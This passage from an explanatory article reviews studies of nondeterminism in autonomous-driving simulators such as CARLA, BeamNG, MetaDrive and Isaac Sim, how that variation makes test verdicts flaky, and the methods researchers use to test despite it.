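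To design the experiment, the tester writes a few scenarios in which every actor follows a fixed path. The scenarios should cover every type of actor that the real tests will use, and include runs without collisions as a baseline for the runs with them. If cars in the real tests might hit walls or lamp posts, some cars in these scenarios should too. The tester also sets the tolerance, perhaps after some trial and error, and decides how long each run lasts. In the Bristol experiment, one car began to diverge about 5 seconds after a crash it took no part in, and a ten-second run would have been too short to catch this.

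The simulator settings are the fixed time step, synchronous mode, fixed random seeds and single software version discussed earlier. For the external settings, the tester checks the computer's memory for faults, closes other programs, and then raises the load in steps with programs such as stress, which occupies the main processor, and gpu-burn, which occupies the graphics processor. Running several copies of the simulator at once would also raise the load. This gives less precise control, but it is closer to how a team would run a large set of tests. If the real tests include a driving system, the tester treats it as another possible source of variation and checks it separately.

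The tester changes one thing at a time throughout, so any change in the spread has only one likely explanation. This method can miss causes that act together. In the CARLA experiment, raising the simulator's priority helped when the computer was under heavy load, but a tester who tried it only on an idle machine might have dismissed it.

During execution, the tester repeats each test and logs every actor's position, the computer's load and how long each pass of the game loop took. In the analysis, the tester compares max σ under each condition with the tolerance. If max σ exceeds the tolerance, the tester has to add a control for that condition or exclude it from the real tests.

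Chance and colleagues advise multiplying the number of runs by ten until the tester is confident that max σ will stay within tolerance. They give no rule for when that confidence is justified. By a standard statistical rule, if none of n runs strays, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of stray runs is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, the upper limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs and 0.03% after 10,000. At 20 seconds per run in real time, 10,000 runs of one scenario take more than two days, and the tester has to repeat them at every load level. The tester should also count stray runs directly, since max σ can hide them.

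The working advice for testers who use CARLA is to end a test at the first collision and keep the load at or below 75%, or below 50% if they need a smaller spread. Stopping at the collision has little downside when the only question is whether the car crashes, but it rules out tests of what happens next, such as whether a second car avoids the wreck.

Chance and colleagues suggest that testers who need more repeatability than a game engine offers could consider commercial simulators. They name rFpro, whose makers claim it is fully deterministic, but they did not test that claim. They hope for a new deterministic driving simulator that would control every source of variation, including scheduling, much as the debugger rr does. The debugger records one run of a program and replays it exactly, which helps an engineer find out why a car crashed. But copying rr would not be enough to test a fix,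 because the recording doesn't cover what the changed driving system would do.

### Verdicts that change between runs

The Bristol experiment left open whether a difference of a few centimetres matters once a driving system reacts to it. Suppose the system turns across traffic only if the gap before the next oncoming car is at least 4 seconds. If that car travels at 10 m/s, a 2 cm shift in its position changes the gap by 2 milliseconds. This changes the decision only if the gap was within 2 milliseconds of the limit, which is unlikely for any one car. But at 20 steps per second, the system makes 6,000 decisions in five minutes, and each one affects what it faces next.

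Osikowicz and colleagues tested this in CARLA 0.9.10.1, with drives of about that length. They split the 25 long scenarios of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark for driving systems, into 128 shorter ones. The driving system was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and laser-scanner data into steering, throttle and braking. They ran each scenario ten times and counted how often the car broke each of eight rules, such as not hitting other vehicles and not running red lights.

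In 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%), the counts differed between runs. Most of these had two different outcomes, but 12 had three or more. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most, with an average standard deviation of 0.30 per run in those 40 scenarios, compared with 0.09 or less for every other rule. The number of collisions with pedestrians didn't vary.

Repeated runs of one scenario ended very differently. The test car arrived at a four-way stop at the same time as a red car. In one run it crossed safely, and in another it hit the red car. In a third, neither car moved. In a fourth, the two cars blocked the junction until traffic built up, and then the test car pushed through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions caused this variation, but they did not measure how large those differences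 were before the outcomes diverged.

The instability in the least stable scenario had a different cause. Because of a bug, the car drove straight through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. The researchers suspect a fault in the collision sensor of CARLA 0.9.10.1, which could report several collisions in a single frame. The driving looked consistent and only the number of reported collisions varied, so a tester who measured max σ might well have found nothing wrong.

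For their 31.3% figure, Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as potentially flaky even if the car failed the test every time, for example by running one red light in some runs and two in others. They also let each run continue after a collision, so some of the variation may come from what happened afterwards, which the Bristol group advised testers to discard. On the other hand, ten runs can easily miss rarer failures. A scenario that ends differently in one run out of 20 has a 60% chance of looking stable over ten.

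Osikowicz and colleagues attribute the variation to the simulator because TransFuser++ doesn't learn while it drives and they could control its randomness. This is reasonable, but they don't report feeding the network identical images and comparing its commands. Parallel calculations on a graphics processor can round differently from run to run, so the network may have contributed to the variation.

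### Whether game engines are to blame

The same researchers also tested MetaDrive, a lighter simulator designed for training driving systems. They ran 200 scenarios ten times each and found no differences between repeated runs, even in the paths of all the vehicles at every time step. To get this result, they had to reset the simulated environment before each scenario, because it did not start up properly when they ran several scenarios in sequence.

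MetaDrive also runs on a game engine, the open-source Panda3D, and calculates motion with the Bullet physics library. Osikowicz and colleagues cite the Bristol experiment as confirming that some variation is unavoidable in simulators built on game engines, but their own MetaDrive result shows that a game engine can repeat tests exactly, at least in simple scenes. MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the driving system was a small neural network that used distance measurements instead of camera images. The comparison therefore doesn't show which part of CARLA causes its variation.

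An earlier study, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), suggests that the scene and the driving system greatly affect repeatability. It compared five combinations of simulator, driving system and test, using CARLA and BeamNG, a simulator that grew out of a driving game. Every test was run ten times. *Empirical Software Engineering* published the study in March 2024.

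They defined two kinds of flakiness. Soft flakiness is the difference between the highest and lowest score a test gets over repeated runs, so unlike max σ, it doesn't average out a single odd run. Hard flakiness means some runs pass and others fail. For example, suppose a test fails if the car comes within 0.5 m of another vehicle, and in three runs the closest distances are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 m. The soft flakiness is 0.7 m, but there is no hard flakiness because all three runs pass. A fourth run at 0.4 m would make the test hard flaky.

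Amini and colleagues scored each drive on up to four measures: lane-keeping, distance from other cars, distance from fixed objects, and whether the car reached its destination. The table gives the rate of hard flakiness for the worst measure in each combination.

| Simulator | Driving system | Scene | Tests | Hard flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG | Built-in | One car on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
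| CARLA | Pylot | Junction with traffic | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA | Built-in | Junction with traffic | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA | TransFuser | Junction with traffic | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in | Junction with traffic | 1,000 | 74% |

A single flakiness rate for CARLA or BeamNG would mean little, because rates varied widely within each simulator. BeamNG had both the lowest and the highest rates, with the same driving system. On lane-keeping alone, its rate rose from 1% on the empty road to 67% at the junction. In CARLA, the driving system also made a large difference. TransFuser, an earlier version of TransFuser++, controls the car with a single neural network, whereas Pylot passes the output of several networks to a conventional controller, which Amini and colleagues suggest smooths out small errors.

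Amini and colleagues counted a test as soft flaky if its scores on a measure varied by more than 5% of the largest variation they had seen for that measure. They give a range of 4% to 68% of tests in their introduction, but the rate reaches 98% in their detailed results, for TransFuser's distance to its destination. Such a high rate can be harmless. In this case, none of those tests changed from pass to fail, and the largest variation in distance was tiny.

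The researchers also watched recordings of 40 flaky tests to see whether they could throw out the glitches. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets vanished from under the car. In 11 others a car became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning round, and the remaining 28 looked like ordinary driving. Filtering out obviously broken runs would therefore leave most of the variation.

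Repeating tests exposed failures that single runs missed. With Pylot, 66 of 1,000 tests brought the car too close to another vehicle at least once in ten runs, while 1,000 single runs caught only 19 such failures. For CARLA's built-in driving system, the reported figures are 645 tests that failed at least once in ten runs and none that failed in single runs. These figures are hard to believe because they imply that most tests were hard flaky on that measure, yet Amini and colleagues put the rate at under 7%.

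Like Osikowicz and colleagues, they did not establish what caused the variation. The possible causes they list are bugs, timing differences between the simulator and the driving system, and random noise that both simulators add to camera images to make them more realistic. If noise is responsible, the verdicts would still change even if the engine's physics repeated perfectly.

### CARLA's promise of identical runs

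CARLA's developers have worked on repeatability since the version that the Bristol group tested. In CARLA 0.9.11, released in December 2020, they added the seed for background traffic. They also took over the animation of pedestrians struck by cars, which Unreal Engine had controlled with some randomness. The new animations look less realistic but repeat by default. The same release changed the wheel and collision physics, which matters because cars accounted for all the measurable variation in the Bristol experiment.

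In the current manual, CARLA's developers go further, stating that the simulator supports repeatable physics and collisions if the tester uses synchronous mode and a fixed time step, and follows the advice described earlier on reloading the world and batching commands. They write that "running these steps will ensure the same outcome for every simulation run." In the manual's example, the program loads the map, switches on synchronous mode and then reloads the map with an option that keeps the settings. It also fixes the seed for background traffic.

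Neither the Bristol experiment nor the study of 128 scenarios tests this promise, because both used releases older than 0.9.11. Chance and colleagues used 0.9.6. Osikowicz and colleagues used 0.9.10.1, although they advise other researchers to use the latest release. Amini and colleagues don't give a version. They used synchronous mode, fixed seeds and deterministic background traffic, but don't mention reloading the world or batching commands. Benchmark software may do some of this automatically, so these omissions don't prove that anyone skipped the steps.

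In their 2026 study, Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA test five times and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 out of 100. The driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Two of the five runs used exactly the same command. As in the Bristol experiment, the differences began at a collision, but this time the runs matched exactly until then.

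That exact match may mean that CARLA now repeats ordinary driving better than version 0.9.6 did, though one test is weak evidence. The divergence at the collision conflicts with the manual's claim but doesn't refute it, because Bulat and colleagues don't name their CARLA version or say whether they followed every step. A better test would be to run a scenario with a car crash 1,000 times in the latest release, following the manual's instructions exactly, and compare the traces.

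Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, where repeated simulations matched to the last bit. Isaac Sim calculates motion with PhysX, and CARLA's vehicles use an older version of the same software. Many of the robot's runs ended in contact with an obstacle, so collisions don't necessarily make simulations with this kind of physics diverge. However, the researchers used only one version of Isaac Sim and one type of graphics processor.

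### Testing with simulators that vary

Most later researchers have accepted that runs differ and looked for ways to test despite this, the simplest being to repeat each test. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before a main experiment. This takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. Bulat and colleagues treat every run as one random sample and report a range of uncertainty with each result.

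In the tests with Pylot, Amini and colleagues found that running each test twice revealed only 44% of the tests with notable soft flakiness, and running each four times revealed 70%. They therefore trained programs to predict, from a test's description and its scores in one run, whether more runs would give different scores. For Pylot, the best program identified 76% of the flaky tests, and 92% of the tests it flagged were flaky. A random search that used such predictions to decide which tests to repeat needed 3,631 simulations, compared with 10,000 when it ran every test ten times, but the failures it found were slightly less severe.

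Although a trained predictor needs only one run of a test, training it takes many runs. The researchers ran 1,000 tests ten times each, which for Pylot, at 5.6 minutes per run, comes to about 39 days of simulation. They expect to need a new predictor for each pair of simulator and driving system. The predictors detect soft flakiness, so a warning doesn't mean the test's verdict will change.

Another approach is to use several simulators at once. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes MultiSim, a program that searches for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in more than one simulator. On average, 70% of the failures it found also occurred in all three simulators in the study, compared with 47% when the search used only one. This helps engineers avoid investigating faults that come from a simulator rather than the driving system. But it can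 also discard real dangers, because a failure that appears in only one simulator may reflect something that the others model badly. Tests still need to be repeated in each simulator, because a failure that occurs half the time in each of two simulators will appear in both only a quarter of the time if the test is run once in each.

Valle and colleagues sped up their statistical method of shortening failing tests for debugging. Their program tries several cuts before checking them with repeated runs, and it searches for calm moments in the simulation from which a shorter test could start. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because the cuts removed events that added random variation. They tested the method on lift software and a small mobile robot, but not yet on cars in traffic.

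Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, avoid the need for exact repeats. They note that CARLA's pedestrians can move at random even with the same seed, unlike the Bristol pedestrians, who followed fixed waypoints. Their method starts with a diagram of what should affect what, then uses statistics to estimate those effects from ordinary, uncontrolled runs. A tester could use it to check, for example, that changing the model of car doesn't change how often it crashes, but not to find out why one particular car hit one particular pedestrian.
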